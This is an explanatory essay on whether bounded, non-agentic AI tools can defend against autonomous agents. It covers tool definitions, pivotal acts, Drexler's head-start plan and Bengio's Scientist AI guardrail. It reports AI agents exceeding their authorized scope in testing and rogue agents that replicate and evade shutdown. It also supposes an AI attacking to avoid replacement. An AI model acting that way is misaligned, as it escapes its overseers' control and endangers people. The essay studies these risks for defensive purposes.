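# Can bounded tool AI defend against autonomous agents built by others?

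## What counts as a bounded tool, and what would it have to defend against?

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that helps people with tasks and leaves the decisions to them. Agents, by contrast, work toward a goal by taking actions themselves. Many safety researchers prefer tools because there is little reason to expect a program that pursues no goal to deceive people or resist shutdown. But a developer who builds only tools can't stop others from building agents. Agents released by a criminal, a rival state or a careless developer may still attack a hospital that uses only tools, so it matters a great deal how well tools can defend against them.

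The worry that others will build autonomous agents is about as old as the idea of tool AI. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with dangerous AI, for neglecting tools. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces that part of the critique. Some people had told Karnofsky that somebody would build agents anyway, to gain power before competitors did. He answered that this called for security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not say what those measures would be or whether tools could supply them.

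### Four ways of using AI

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver decides whether to take it. An agent would run the same calculation and then act on the result. Programmers can often set up the same software to do either, so the label "tool" describes how a model is used better than it describes the model itself. For example, the same language model can draft a memo for a manager and administer the company's servers.

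Advisory AI answers questions and proposes actions, and a person carries out any actions that follow. The essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which criticizes the approach, uses "tool AI" only for systems that do informational work, such as classification or prediction, while humans approve and execute every action. Scientist AI, the goal-free question-answering system that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, would also be advisory.

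Pre-authorized software acts immediately, but only in ways that people approved beforehand for stated conditions. For example, a bank's system blocks a card when a payment matches a pattern of fraud. It doesn't need anyone's approval at that moment because someone approved the response when the bank adopted the rule.

A task-limited agent has one job, a human director and a set of limits. A hospital might assign an agent to patch a known flaw on forty named servers by Friday, using an account that can access only those servers. Within those limits, the agent plans its own steps without the director approving each one.

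An open-ended agent has a goal with no natural end, such as increasing a company's revenue, and no firm limits on what it may do or use to pursue it. An agent can be open-ended even if a person wrote its goal. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes the extreme case, a system that earns enough to pay its own computing bills, copies itself across rented machines and keeps running without human participation.

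Bounded tool AI is AI that performs tasks people set, within limits on its actions, duration and resources, and pursues no open-ended goal of its own. Advisory AI and pre-authorized software easily qualify, while open-ended agents don't qualify under anyone's definition. Task-limited agents fit the wording of this definition, but people disagree about whether they count.

The strict usage excludes them because they execute actions. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's online essay *Keep The Future Human*, uses a different criterion. It attributes the danger to combining high autonomy, generality and capability in one system, so an auction-bidding bot, which is autonomous but narrow, is still a tool. If a system acts by itself, Aguirre requires a guarantee on its scope of action, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure. Karnofsky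 made a smaller concession in the same direction, saying that people could stop reviewing particular steps in a tool's data collection once those steps had proved themselves.

Whether a tool counts as bounded depends largely on whether its limits hold in practice. After the agent intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it strays outside its permitted scope. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time when it ran without OpenAI's product safeguards. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0% of cases. The 48% rate is evidence against calling such agents bounded just because their instructions contain a boundary. The 0% rate suggests that developers can train out this fault, at least under test conditions, but it falls well short of the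 guarantee described in *Keep The Future Human*, which might be a formal proof that a person can always shut the program down.

Other limits do not depend on the model's good behavior. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists ten principles for managing agents. They include least privilege (an agent gets only the access its task needs), interruptibility (people can stop it) and human oversight. The paper adds that the practices behind these principles vary considerably in maturity.

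Whether task-limited agents count as tools determines what a tools-only defender can use. If they count, the defender can send software through its own network to look for intruders and repair weaknesses, with people assigning the task. If they don't, the defender is limited to advice that a person must act on and automatic responses programmed in advance. People who agree on all the facts about computer security could therefore still disagree about whether tools suffice, because they define tools differently.

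### Speed, capability and agency

Speed, autonomy and intelligence are different properties, but people who discuss attacks at machine speed tend to assume that a fast attacker is autonomous and that an autonomous one is intelligent. An ordinary piece of security software illustrates the difference.

Suppose an employee opens a bad attachment and a malicious program begins to encrypt the files on a laptop. A monitoring program on the laptop detects hundreds of file changes within a few seconds, a pattern the security team has listed as a sign of infection. It then blocks every network connection except the one to the security team's console, so the infection can no longer spread from that machine. All of this can happen before anyone looks at a screen. The monitoring program doesn't plan or model the intruder, and it would respond the same way if a badly configured backup job caused the same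 pattern.

Whether the isolation program is autonomous depends on the definition. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which designers intend a system to run without its user's involvement, which makes the isolation program highly autonomous. The paper gives a similar example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision, and describes it as having high autonomy but low agency. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a definition that leads to the opposite conclusion, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook. Under that definition, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perception and learning, so the isolation program has almost none. The textbook's definition is more useful for safety here,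 because the program can take only one action, which people chose in advance.

Agency is harder to define, and *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed definition. Bengio and colleagues break it into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others) and intelligence, each a matter of degree. A chess program prefers winning to losing, so it has a goal, but it can only move pieces. By their definition, even some plain classifiers have slight preferences, such as an infection detector that a security team has tuned to count a missed infection as twice as bad as a false alarm. Calling this a preference seems right, and the preference seems harmless. An autonomous agent is different because it chooses and carries out long sequences of actions toward a goal without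 a person approving the steps.

Bengio and colleagues count intelligence as one component of agency, but they hold that a generally intelligent system can still be non-agentic if it lacks goals and has few ways to act. They concede that this separation between intelligence and agency is fragile. A user could repeatedly ask such a system what an agent would do next to reach some goal, and have another program carry out each answer. The combination would be an agent, even though the system itself had not changed.

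An intruder who knows the isolation program's rule can evade it by encrypting files slowly enough to stay under the limit. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic "circuit-breakers", similar to trading halts on stock exchanges, mainly for accidents. Against an AI that adapts to the defense, he prefers a graduated series of measures that people deliberately authorize. A pre-authorized response, in which software takes an approved action at once, is therefore faster but somewhat less flexible than a human-approved response, which waits for a person's consent.

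### Who or what is attacking

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long their tasks would take a person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models do worse where the work needs judgment. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for its own employees.

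That unevenness is little comfort to a defender. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links the fastest gains to work whose success a computer can check. Breaking into a system is largely work of that kind. For example, a program can check whether a password opens an account.

The most familiar threat is an agent directed by criminals or state hackers. They pick the victim and collect the proceeds, and the agent does work that once required a team. However capable the agent is, a court can still punish the people directing it, or another government can threaten them.

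A rogue agent is an autonomous agent that acts outside the control or intentions of whoever built or runs it. A mild case is an agent that strays beyond its assignment for an hour. The extreme case is what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls rogue replication, in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown until a self-sustaining population outlives the original task and no single party has the authority to switch it off everywhere. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that deterrence might fail against such agents, because it requires an adversary that perceives threats and changes its behavior to avoid punishment. Sanctions or lawsuits may not influence a program that secures its own computing power.

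It is not obvious how seriously to take the severe kind of rogue agent. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. It rated autonomous replication "speculative" because its two studies on the subject had conflicting results. But its evidence stops with models from mid-2025, which are old by late 2026. Even in the older tests summarized in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), models succeeded at component tasks such as renting cloud machines and writing programs that spread themselves. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* already describes AI behavior that undermines control as a major practical problem for safety testing. Defenders should plan for rogue agents, though nobody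 can say how often the severe kind would appear.

The remaining threat is an autonomous system that a rival deploys on purpose. A state might let such a system run its cyber operations indefinitely, or a company might let one run its trading. A hacking campaign has a target and an end, but here the rival delegates a whole function. Nothing has malfunctioned, and perhaps nobody has broken a law. The rival also owns the data centers, so a defender can't ask a hosting company to shut the system down. The rival's leaders can still negotiate, at least while they remain in charge. Uuk and colleagues describe a "passive" loss of control, in which people under competitive pressure delegate decisions until oversight becomes impractical, and a deliberate deployment could drift into that. A criminal's agent could likewise keep running after the criminal loses control of it.

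### What it would mean to suffice

Defenders can respond to any of these in several ways. Suppose an agent attacks a hospital. Containment means cutting the intruder off from the systems and credentials it needs to continue, so the hospital isolates the infected machines and cancels the stolen passwords, though the agent may still be running on a server abroad. Interdiction means finding the hostile agent and stopping it or removing its resources, as when investigators trace the server and its owner shuts it down. Resilience is the ability to resist, absorb and recover from attacks without first stopping the attacker. For the hospital, this means sound software, clean backups and a paper routine that lets doctors keep treating patients while systems are down.

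The terms "containment" and "resilience" are used somewhat differently elsewhere. Gruetzemacher's containment is on a far larger scale and can include shutting down networks or power supplies, while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies resilience to whole societies and adds the capacity to adapt. The Singapore Consensus made societal resilience a fourth main area of research this year, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunction had shown that prevention alone was not enough.

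Whether bounded tools are enough depends on what the defense must achieve. A modest standard is tolerable losses, where attacks continue but firms, insurers and the public can absorb the cost, as they now do with card fraud. Another is no catastrophe, where no attack kills people on a large scale or does society irreparable damage. The strictest standard, at least in what must happen to the attacker, is no survivors, which requires every hostile agent to be gone eventually.

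Meeting one of these demands doesn't guarantee meeting the others. An agent might live off petty fraud, with copies on rented servers in a dozen countries. If banks absorb the losses and nobody dies, the defense has met the first two demands and failed the last. Another agent could cut off a region's electricity for two weeks in January before engineers delete every copy. The defense would then have failed in the way that matters most, even though no hostile agent survives.

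Stix and colleagues, as summarized by Uuk and colleagues, grade loss of control by severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the consequences are to interrupt). They name three degrees. "Deviation" is low on both counts, "bounded" loss of control is severe but brief, and "strict" loss of control is severe and lasting. The petty-fraud agent fits none of them because it does little harm but never goes away. Yet a defense that relies on resilience would have to tolerate this kind of case.

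Whether people could tolerate some agents surviving depends partly on what those agents do next. Old computer worms still circulate on neglected machines years after their release, and hardly anyone counts that as a defeat. But those worms don't change themselves, while the systems that *Self-Sovereign Agent* describes can revise their own code and strategies. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained adversary might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and start again once the emergency measures relax. He accepts survival during containment, but wants the threat eliminated before anyone lifts the restrictions.

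## Why might bounded tools fail against other people's agents?

The objection to relying on bounded tools has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Someone will build and release autonomous agents without adequate safeguards.
2. Other people's decision to use only tools does not stop this.
3. The agents will act faster, for longer and on more fronts than people can direct tools.
4. At least one of the resulting failures could be irreversible.
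5. Bounded tools therefore do not suffice for defense.

The argument that bounded tools might fail against other people's agents grew out of a 2012 debate between Karnofsky and the Singularity Institute. They disagreed mostly about whether tool AI was feasible and safe, and other people's agents were a side issue. Writers on AI risk added the claims about defense later, usually a piece at a time.

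Three of the premises are empirical: someone will release reckless agents, people will be too slow to direct the defense, and any failure would be permanent. The fourth, that choosing tools doesn't stop others from building agents, is closer to a truism, at least if nobody uses the tools to stop them. Even if all four are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the argument also has to show that being outpaced leads to the irreversible failure. An agent could outpace a hospital's staff at every step and still do no lasting damage because the hospital keeps its backups offline.

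### Others will build agents

Karnofsky argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that a programmer who builds agents to get ahead of competitors is already ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, so there was no reason to expect that programmer to adopt the institute's theory of how to build friendly agents, especially since doing so would slow the project down. He was right that reckless builders are a problem for every approach to AI safety, since publishing a method for building safe agents doesn't stop a careless developer any more than publishing a good tool does. But this doesn't help a hospital that has to withstand the careless developer's agent.

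People might keep building agents even if tools worked well. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that customers want results, and that advice is only a substitute. A driver, for example, would rather be taken to the destination than given directions. The essay accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow adoption, but it expects the commercial and military pressure to persist. The engineer Eric Drexler argues instead that narrow systems will win economically. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which supplements a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that developers can't get docile tools just by wanting them, because training a model to be more effective tends to make it more driven.

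Agents exist now, but it is still a forecast that someone will release one dangerous enough to matter. Yudkowsky made that forecast in 2022 in *AGI Ruin*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work at least as well as people. *AGI Ruin* predicts that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The essay doesn't derive these numbers, and they are probably best read as an illustration of how quickly chips and know-how spread.

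Yudkowsky is less gloomy about the leaders themselves. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, he says that at least some people at the top companies would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he worries about what happens once the technology spreads beyond them. If that is the danger, the first premise depends partly on policy, since governments might slow the spread. Yudkowsky thinks this would only delay the danger unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

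Tools might even make the problem worse. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models that are good at planning, though largely harmless on their own, would speed up dangerous agents once someone builds them. *Tools want to become agents* describes how tools could become agents themselves. Suppose a company asks a tool for the best plan that its resources allow. One of those resources is the tool itself, which may be better at carrying out the plan than anyone on the staff, so the best plan may be to let the tool act. A careful company could refuse, but each refusal would give up some performance that a less careful competitor would keep.

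### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky denies that someone could use a tool to prevent dangerous agents. In MIRI's essay, he uses "pivotal act" to mean an act large enough to stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI. He doesn't recommend this, and offers it as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act would take. He claims there are "no pivotal weak acts", meaning that no AI weak enough to be safe could do anything of the kind.

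Yudkowsky argues, roughly, that people who want to stop dangerous AI can't do it today because others oppose them and are about as capable as they are. A harmless system wouldn't change that. He remarks that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one doesn't prevent a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. They would therefore need a system that can do things they couldn't work out for themselves. That system would no longer be weak enough to be safe by default, so its safety would depend on whether its builders designed it correctly.

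Part of the case against bounded tools is that people in Yudkowsky's circle looked for a weak pivotal act and didn't find one. This is some evidence that none exists, but not proof.

The argument also comes close to treating "safe" and "weak" as the same thing. Karnofsky expected tools to be safe because they don't act, however intelligent they are. On his view, an extremely capable adviser could help people design defenses or work out how to verify a treaty without executing anything. Yudkowsky, who was already disagreeing with him about this in 2012, thinks that a system much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing text for them to read. One difficulty is that people often can't check the advice. If a system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure a cancer, biologists may have to trust its prediction of how the protein folds. Anyone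 who still sides with Karnofsky about advice can agree that weak systems can't perform pivotal acts but hold that some safe ones can.

Some researchers have hoped for a "pivotal tool", a powerful system that does one decisive job for its operators and then waits for instructions. It would have little autonomy and a definite stopping point, so it would meet part of the definition of a bounded tool. But the job might be to disable every rival project, which would be hard to do within any sensible limit on actions and resources. The operators would also need a large technical lead, and everyone else would be relying on their good judgment. Less ambitious tools, such as ones that help cure diseases, need no such lead, but they do nothing about other people's agents. They would be enough only if governments jointly restricted those agents.

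Some critics of pivotal acts take the danger seriously. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the case for having one developer forcibly shut down all the others is flawed, and that the plan harms any institution that adopts it. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* accepts Yudkowsky's claim about weak acts, but favors reaching the same outcome through a process distributed across many institutions. It considers this safer because of how militaries and other laboratories would react to a single laboratory planning to act alone, though it admits that the coordination problems are very hard. If the distributed approach is feasible, bounded tools could contribute to it, because no single system would have to be strong enough to do the whole job.

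Yudkowsky focuses on prevention because he thinks defense after release would be hopeless. One of his examples is an AI that can hack enough machines to build something smarter than itself. If its goals were wrong, he expects it would kill everyone, so people would never get a second try.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, which examines whether defensive AI could prevent a takeover, also considers weaker attackers. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might attack immediately, even with poor odds, because waiting means certain defeat. It might black out cities and disrupt banks but still lose, and people would then have a warning and another chance. The claim that a single failure could be irreversible is therefore much stronger for the attackers Yudkowsky has in mind than for these early ones. Even an early attacker could do permanent harm, though,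 if it got someone to make a dangerous pathogen.

### Speed, initiative, scale and freedom from law

The premise that agents would outmatch people with tools combines several advantages. An attacker can have any one without the others, and most have little to do with agency.

The argument from speed relies on Amdahl's law, which gives the overall speedup when one part of a process gets faster. If a step takes up a fraction *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole process becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. Suppose software needs one minute to detect an intrusion and propose a response, and an analyst needs nine minutes to approve it. Even if the software became instantaneous, the process would still take nine minutes, which is only about 11% faster. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies the law to high-frequency trading. If a human overseer accounts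 for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up the trading software can at most double the speed of each decision.

This is a good argument against advisory AI, but pre-authorized software doesn't have to wait nine minutes for the analyst. Cars already apply stability control without asking the driver, and people don't worry that the car has goals of its own. Even a high-frequency trading program can do little besides place and cancel orders.

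Agency helps more when an attack is unfamiliar. The same essay argues that agents also learn better than tools, because they can try things and see what happens. AlphaGo, the Go program, first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. Models that learn only from human games can have serious trouble with certain simple strategies that are so bad that no human in the data used them. A security program that has studied only past intrusions might have the same trouble with an attack no human hacker would try.

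This is a real advantage, but it comes mostly from how the system trains. A developer could let a defensive program practice against simulated intruders for months and then install it with a short list of permitted actions. The essay also argues more generally that an agent can always match a tool because it can choose to only give advice. With enough data, that is probably true of performance, but a hospital deciding which system to install also has to consider the chance that the agent itself causes harm.

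An attacker also has the initiative, because it can choose which weakness to exploit and when, while defenders must secure them all. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* states an extreme version as the "single domain theorem": if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is sufficient for takeover, the entire defense fails. For example, excellent network security wouldn't stop an engineered plague. The theorem is nearly true by definition. The hard part is finding out whether any such domain exists. The essay rates biology as strongly favoring attackers at present, though it calls its estimates speculative.

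*Michael Thiessen's Shortform* gives the example of an AI that guards a house. The guard can't just wait for attacks, because another AI could cut off the power or destroy the guard's processor with a laser. To be sure of protecting the house, the guard would have to monitor and control a much larger part of the world.

Human attackers also have the initiative, so this advantage doesn't depend on the attacker being an autonomous agent. A more autonomous defender wouldn't overcome it while confined to the systems it protects. The defender would need the right to act on other people's systems, and their owners might reasonably object, whether it was an agent or a person with good software.

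Karnofsky also worries about scale. In *AI could defeat all of us combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he argues that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and command more resources. If they then coordinated against humanity, they would have the advantage without being any cleverer than people.

An attacker who tries many times is also likely to succeed eventually, even if each attempt will probably fail. If each attempt to break into a hospital has a one in a thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one of a thousand independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defender who notices one can repair the weakness behind it, and an attacker can learn from the failure.

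Defenders can copy software as easily as attackers can, but they can't copy the people who direct it. If 50 analysts face 10,000 intrusions at once, each has 200 to handle. That is far too many if every intrusion requires several human decisions, but if software resolves 99 out of 100, each analyst has only two left. Large numbers of attacks are therefore a serious problem for tools that need a person for every action, but much less of one for pre-authorized software or task-limited agents. Persistence is also less of a problem for automated defenses, since a program can monitor a network for as long as an agent can probe it, even if that is months.

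A hostile agent can also break laws that a defender has to obey. It can spend stolen money, spread to any server it manages to hack and manipulate people into helping. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* examines the legal forms a defensive AI could take. A private security company can protect its clients' systems but may have few rights beyond them. Police can act only on their own state's territory, and only after someone has broken a law. An army or a secret service can operate abroad but risks starting a wider conflict. An AI that had taken over the functions of a state could do whatever the constitution allowed, but it might need a democratic mandate of its own.

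Defenders may also need the owner's permission to stop an attacking system. If an AI has escaped, its owner can give that permission. But if the owner wants it to take over, or doesn't believe it is a threat, perhaps only the police could intervene, and only after it had broken a law.

These legal limits apply to agents as much as to tools. The defenders in the essay are AIs that could take over the world but do what their operators intend, and the law still restricts them because it restricts their operators. More autonomy wouldn't remove those limits. Permission to break the law might, but the essay raises the possibility of a public backlash so strong that the defensive AI would have to seize power itself to keep operating. Lawful defenders also have advantages an outlaw may lack, including public credibility and the cooperation of the authorities. The essay concludes that the overall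 balance is uncertain.

### Byrnes's case against relying on good AI

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that in many scenarios defenders would lose even with powerful AGIs on their side. An AI-generated abstract of the essay gives four reasons: attacking is easier than defending, people don't trust even good AGIs, the defenders' resources are limited, and a successful defense requires preventing bad AGIs from arising. According to the abstract, better cybersecurity, global coordination and a more resilient society are unlikely to solve these problems.

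As an example of the trust problem, suppose a company's AI reports that a rogue agent is running in a foreign data center and proposes to disable the building's power supply. The directors can't verify the report themselves. If they approve the proposal and the report is wrong, they will have sabotaged innocent people's property and perhaps caused an international crisis. Responsible directors would wait for better evidence or call the authorities. The rogue agent, which doesn't need a board's approval to act, could use that time to copy itself elsewhere.

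A well-behaved autonomous defender would have most of the same difficulties. If releasing a pathogen is easier than vaccinating a population, that is true whether an agent or a team of scientists designs the vaccine. Computing power and money limit both agents and tools. Neither a tool nor an agent that stays on its owner's network stops strangers from building dangerous AI. People would probably trust the autonomous defender less, since they can examine a tool's proposal before anyone acts on it. These difficulties are reasons to doubt that good AI of any kind can protect the world, and they don't by themselves favor agents over tools.

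The measures Byrnes considers potentially adequate are extreme. The abstract lists forcibly preventing anyone from creating AGI, using friendly but "non-corrigible" AGIs as defenders, and building a massive defense system against all AGIs in the aftermath of an AGI-related catastrophe. Byrnes thinks it unlikely that anyone will carry them out, because safe and sufficiently powerful AGI is hard to build, responsible people are reluctant to use it aggressively, and imperfect execution could itself be disastrous.

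Governments could at least try to ban AGI using human inspectors and bounded software. A global defense system might need agents, depending on its design. A non-corrigible AGI, however, is autonomous by definition, because people can't correct it or shut it down. It would avoid the trust problem in an emergency, since the directors in the example would have no veto. But people would have to trust it completely before switching it on, because they couldn't fix any mistakes they found afterwards.

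## How do advocates of non-agentic AI answer the objection?

People who favor tool-like AI mostly accept that somebody will build dangerous agents unless something stops them. Drexler expects very capable tools to arrive first, which would give people time to prepare. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants a goal-free predictor to check what agents do, along with laws and treaties. Aguirre would limit computing power so that nobody can build the most dangerous agents. The AI researcher Yann LeCun worries much less about catastrophe than the others and expects good AI to police bad AI.

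### Drexler's head start

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes advanced AI as a growing range of services, each completing a bounded task with limited time and resources. These services include translation, engineering design, and the development of new services. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* summarizes the premise as "what if future AI looks a lot like current AI, but better?"

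Some of these services are agents. Drexler (2018), in a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, cites self-driving cars and software that runs military tactics at machine speed while commanders choose among strategies. These systems have bounded goals, so they resemble the hospital's patching agent more than Google Maps. Anyone who insists that tools only give advice would say that Drexler is defending something other than tool AI.

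His case for defense depends on the order in which things happen. He argues that the most direct route to superintelligence (abilities far beyond those of people) is to automate AI research piece by piece, and that this route produces services long before it needs to produce a single self-improving agent. People would therefore have superhuman help before they faced a superhuman opponent. Drexler suggests using it in four steps:

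1. Some AI systems design attacks and others design defenses. The simulations make assumptions that favor the attackers but give the defenders far more resources, since nobody would be opposing the defenders while they prepared.
2. People build the defenses that win, with plenty of capacity to spare.
3. Surveillance establishes the most that any untrustworthy group could physically do, such as how much virus a laboratory's equipment could produce.
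4. Security services step in before that capacity becomes dangerous.

An agent might be brilliant and still have no way to take over if defenders already had equally good software and had used it to repair their systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses "superpower" for an ability that substantially exceeds the combined ability of everyone else, and by that definition the agent's talent for hacking would no longer be a superpower. Drexler points out that some practical operating systems already have mathematical proofs of security, though a proof covers only the properties that someone thought to state.

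Drexler handles the problem of speed by separating tactics from strategy. Machines would control fast exchanges, and people would choose the policy behind them. His example is US nuclear strategy, which officials revise over years but which pre-authorizes an overwhelming counterstrike at short notice. He expects that events requiring a completely new strategy within seconds would be rare. He may be right, but even rare events are a serious problem if one is enough to defeat the defense. Some of his readers also object that a network of planners, critics and human decision-makers decides more slowly than a single agent. They prefer "guardian" agents that can keep up with hostile ones.

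The head start is the weakest step. Drexler acknowledges that the same services could help people build dangerous agents, and in 2023 he conceded that language models might have made general agents easier to build than he had thought. The same language model can serve as an adviser or an agent, so attackers could get a capable agent on the day defenders get a capable adviser. Any head start would then depend on developers giving defenders early access.

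Even a real head start might be too short. Suppose a country has 6,000 hospitals and 100 security teams, and a team needs ten days to secure one hospital. Securing them all would take 600 days, so a head start of six months would leave about 70% of the hospitals exposed when the agents arrived.

Drexler gives a partial answer in his more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*. He predicts that AI will break many such bottlenecks by speeding up design, production and deployment together. Governments could then turn to defense late, if analysts had prepared the plans while official policy was still focused on competition. Rivals could verify that these systems were purely defensive, so they would not mistake them for preparations to attack. To allow this verification, governments would negotiate "structured transparency", which reveals particular facts while protecting other secrets,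 using methods such as automated redaction and access that requires several parties' permission.

A late change of course would work better against rival governments, who can negotiate, than against an agent that is already loose. Drexler also assumes that things turn out well and works backward to what that would require, and he says this isn't a prediction. This is a reasonable way to plan, but a hospital can't use it to judge how likely anyone is to carry out the plan in time.

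### Bengio's guardrail

Bengio told Fortune (2026) that he is now "very confident" that people can build AI systems without hidden goals. He is developing a design for one, called Scientist AI, at LawZero, a nonprofit he helped create. The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that answers questions with probabilities.

Two features of the training are supposed to keep Bengio's predictor honest. First, it treats "someone wrote this" and "this is true" as different claims. If a blog post says that a drug is safe, the predictor learns for certain only that the post exists. The drug's safety is one possible explanation for the post, and the author's financial interests might be another. Second, the predictor learns from a fixed set of data, so training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecast that a bank will fail could start a panic that makes the bank fail, and a system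 rewarded for such successes might learn to cause them.

The predictor can then serve as a guardrail, a system that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones, installed by whoever runs that agent. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, compare the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. Let *p*₁ be the estimated probability of harm if the action goes ahead, and *p*₀ the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action if

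ln(*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁)) − ln(*p*₀/(1 − *p*₀)) > α

where α is a threshold that people choose beforehand. Each term on the left is the logarithm of the odds of harm.

*AI Safety* (2026) uses the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose a hospital's agent wants to patch every server at once. The predictor estimates a 3% chance of an outage that harms patients, compared with 0.2% if the agent waits. The difference in log-odds is −3.48 + 6.21, or about 2.74. If the hospital has set the threshold α at 2, the guardrail blocks the patch. The agent then proposes to try the patch on one spare server, and the predictor estimates a 0.4% chance of harm. The difference is now about 0.70, which is below α, so the agent can proceed.

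The comparison with doing nothing matters a great deal for defense. Suppose malicious software is spreading through the hospital and patients have a 40% chance of being harmed if nobody acts. Disconnecting the network would reduce this to 10%. The formula gives −1.79, so the guardrail allows the disconnection. The simpler rule in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares an action's risk with a fixed limit. If the limit were 1%, that rule would block the disconnection and leave patients in greater danger.

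A guardrail is useful only if the predictor has no dangerous goals of its own. In July 2026, LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* announced a formal safety case on this point. Its main theorem is that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors among predictors with about the same training error, and *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

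These numbers are only an illustration. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* should be tiny because a harmful plan would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and that *C* should be small because nothing in training rewards such a pattern. Both arguments seem plausible, but they depend on developers meeting the paper's requirements in a real system. For the step that separates claims from facts, the paper lists requirements but does not give a finished algorithm.

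The theorem also covers less than a hospital would need. It addresses hidden goals in the predictor, but excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse and the safety of any agent built around it. It also excludes hostile inputs, such as documents containing concealed instructions. This is a large omission for security work, where defenders should expect attackers to use such inputs.

Some tests of other guardrails are discouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) examined guardrails that use a model's predictions of the consequences of an agent's actions. Giving the predictions more influence did not steadily improve safety. The guardrails helped protect against harm in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments. They also required substantially more computation and sometimes prevented the agent from completing its task. A well-trained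 Scientist AI might predict better, but a hospital under attack would still have to wait for its answer. Some critics doubt that the design would be as sound in practice as in theory. Others expect it to come too late because the most advanced models are improving quickly and are expensive to match.

### Agents that have no guardrail

Even if all these technical problems were solved, a guardrail would restrain only the agents whose operators install it. A criminal wouldn't install one, and a careless developer might leave it out to save money or switch it off after it blocks something useful.

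Defenders could try using the predictor to screen what arrives from outside. Bengio's *Avoiding Uncontrolled Agency with the Scientist AI* proposes monitors that reject dangerous inputs to untrusted agents as well as dangerous outputs from them. A hospital could extend this idea and screen every incoming message and login. But the predictor would have much less information about an outside agent than about the hospital's own, whose whole plan it can examine when that agent proposes a patch. If an outside agent logs in with a stolen password, the only evidence may be a correct password entered at an unusual hour.

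Hostile logins are also rare, which makes false alarms a problem. If a hospital has 100,000 logins a day and ten are hostile, a monitor that catches all ten but wrongly rejects 0.1% of the others will lock out about 100 staff. Roughly nine in ten of its alarms would be false. This isn't a fatal objection, because the hospital could ask for a second proof of identity instead of refusing entry. But it means the guardrail would be working as an ordinary intrusion detector, with the usual difficulties.

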